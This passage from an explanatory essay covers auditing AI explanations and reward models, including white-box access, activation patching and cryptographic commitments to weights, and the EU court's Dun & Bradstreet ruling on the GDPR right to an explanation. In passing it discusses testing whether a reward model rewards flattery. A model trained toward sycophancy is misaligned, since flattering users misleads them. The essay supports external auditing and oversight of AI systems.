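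An auditor with the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe could also test the explanation itself by repeating the published calculation, trying other baselines, and using activation patching to check whether the contributions match causal effects. If the owner also shares its training records, the auditor can check which reward model the owner used to train the policy.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could identify one correct explanation, even with full access. The examiner could rule out coding errors and unreasonable settings, but many reasonable options would remain. They therefore recommend that such an examiner test the model for the behaviour that matters, such as discrimination. The same applies to reward models. Readers who want to know whether a model rewards flattery will learn more from an auditor's own measurement on rewritten responses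 than from a certificate for the company's table of contributions.

Readers still have to trust the auditor, who may want to please the company if it chooses and pays them. The findings also apply only to the version of the model the auditor examined. The auditor can publish a cryptographic commitment to that version's weights with the report, and the company can then prove that later scores came from the same weights.

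### The right to an explanation in EU law

When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret entitled it to say no more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

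The customer then went to another court, which saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score the company had given her indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment had led to her rejection. A court-appointed expert said that the company should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted it to list scores calculated by the same rule for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation for consistency.

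The Court of Justice ruled that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula or algorithm on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because its calculations are complicated.

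The words "actually applied" matter here because an explanation calculated from a different model would describe a procedure that the company had not applied. A proof like ExpProof's could help a company show that it used the right model, but it would not make the explanation intelligible. The Court did not consider LIME or Shapley values, so it is unclear whether a list of contributions would be enough.

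The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. Such an account resembles a counterfactual explanation and reveals less than a formula. However, the company may be able to choose which of many such changes to report. An authority could limit that choice by specifying which changes the company has to report.

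If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need and requires their staff to keep it confidential. An authority with the necessary experts can therefore compare an explanation with the actual model without making the model public.

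The ruling covers the use of a person's data in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A reward model that scores draft answers during training doesn't normally make such decisions, so a user who wants to know why a chatbot flatters them can't use the ruling to demand its reward model's contributions. The ruling could apply if an employer used a similar model to score job applications and automatically rejected the lowest-scoring applicants.
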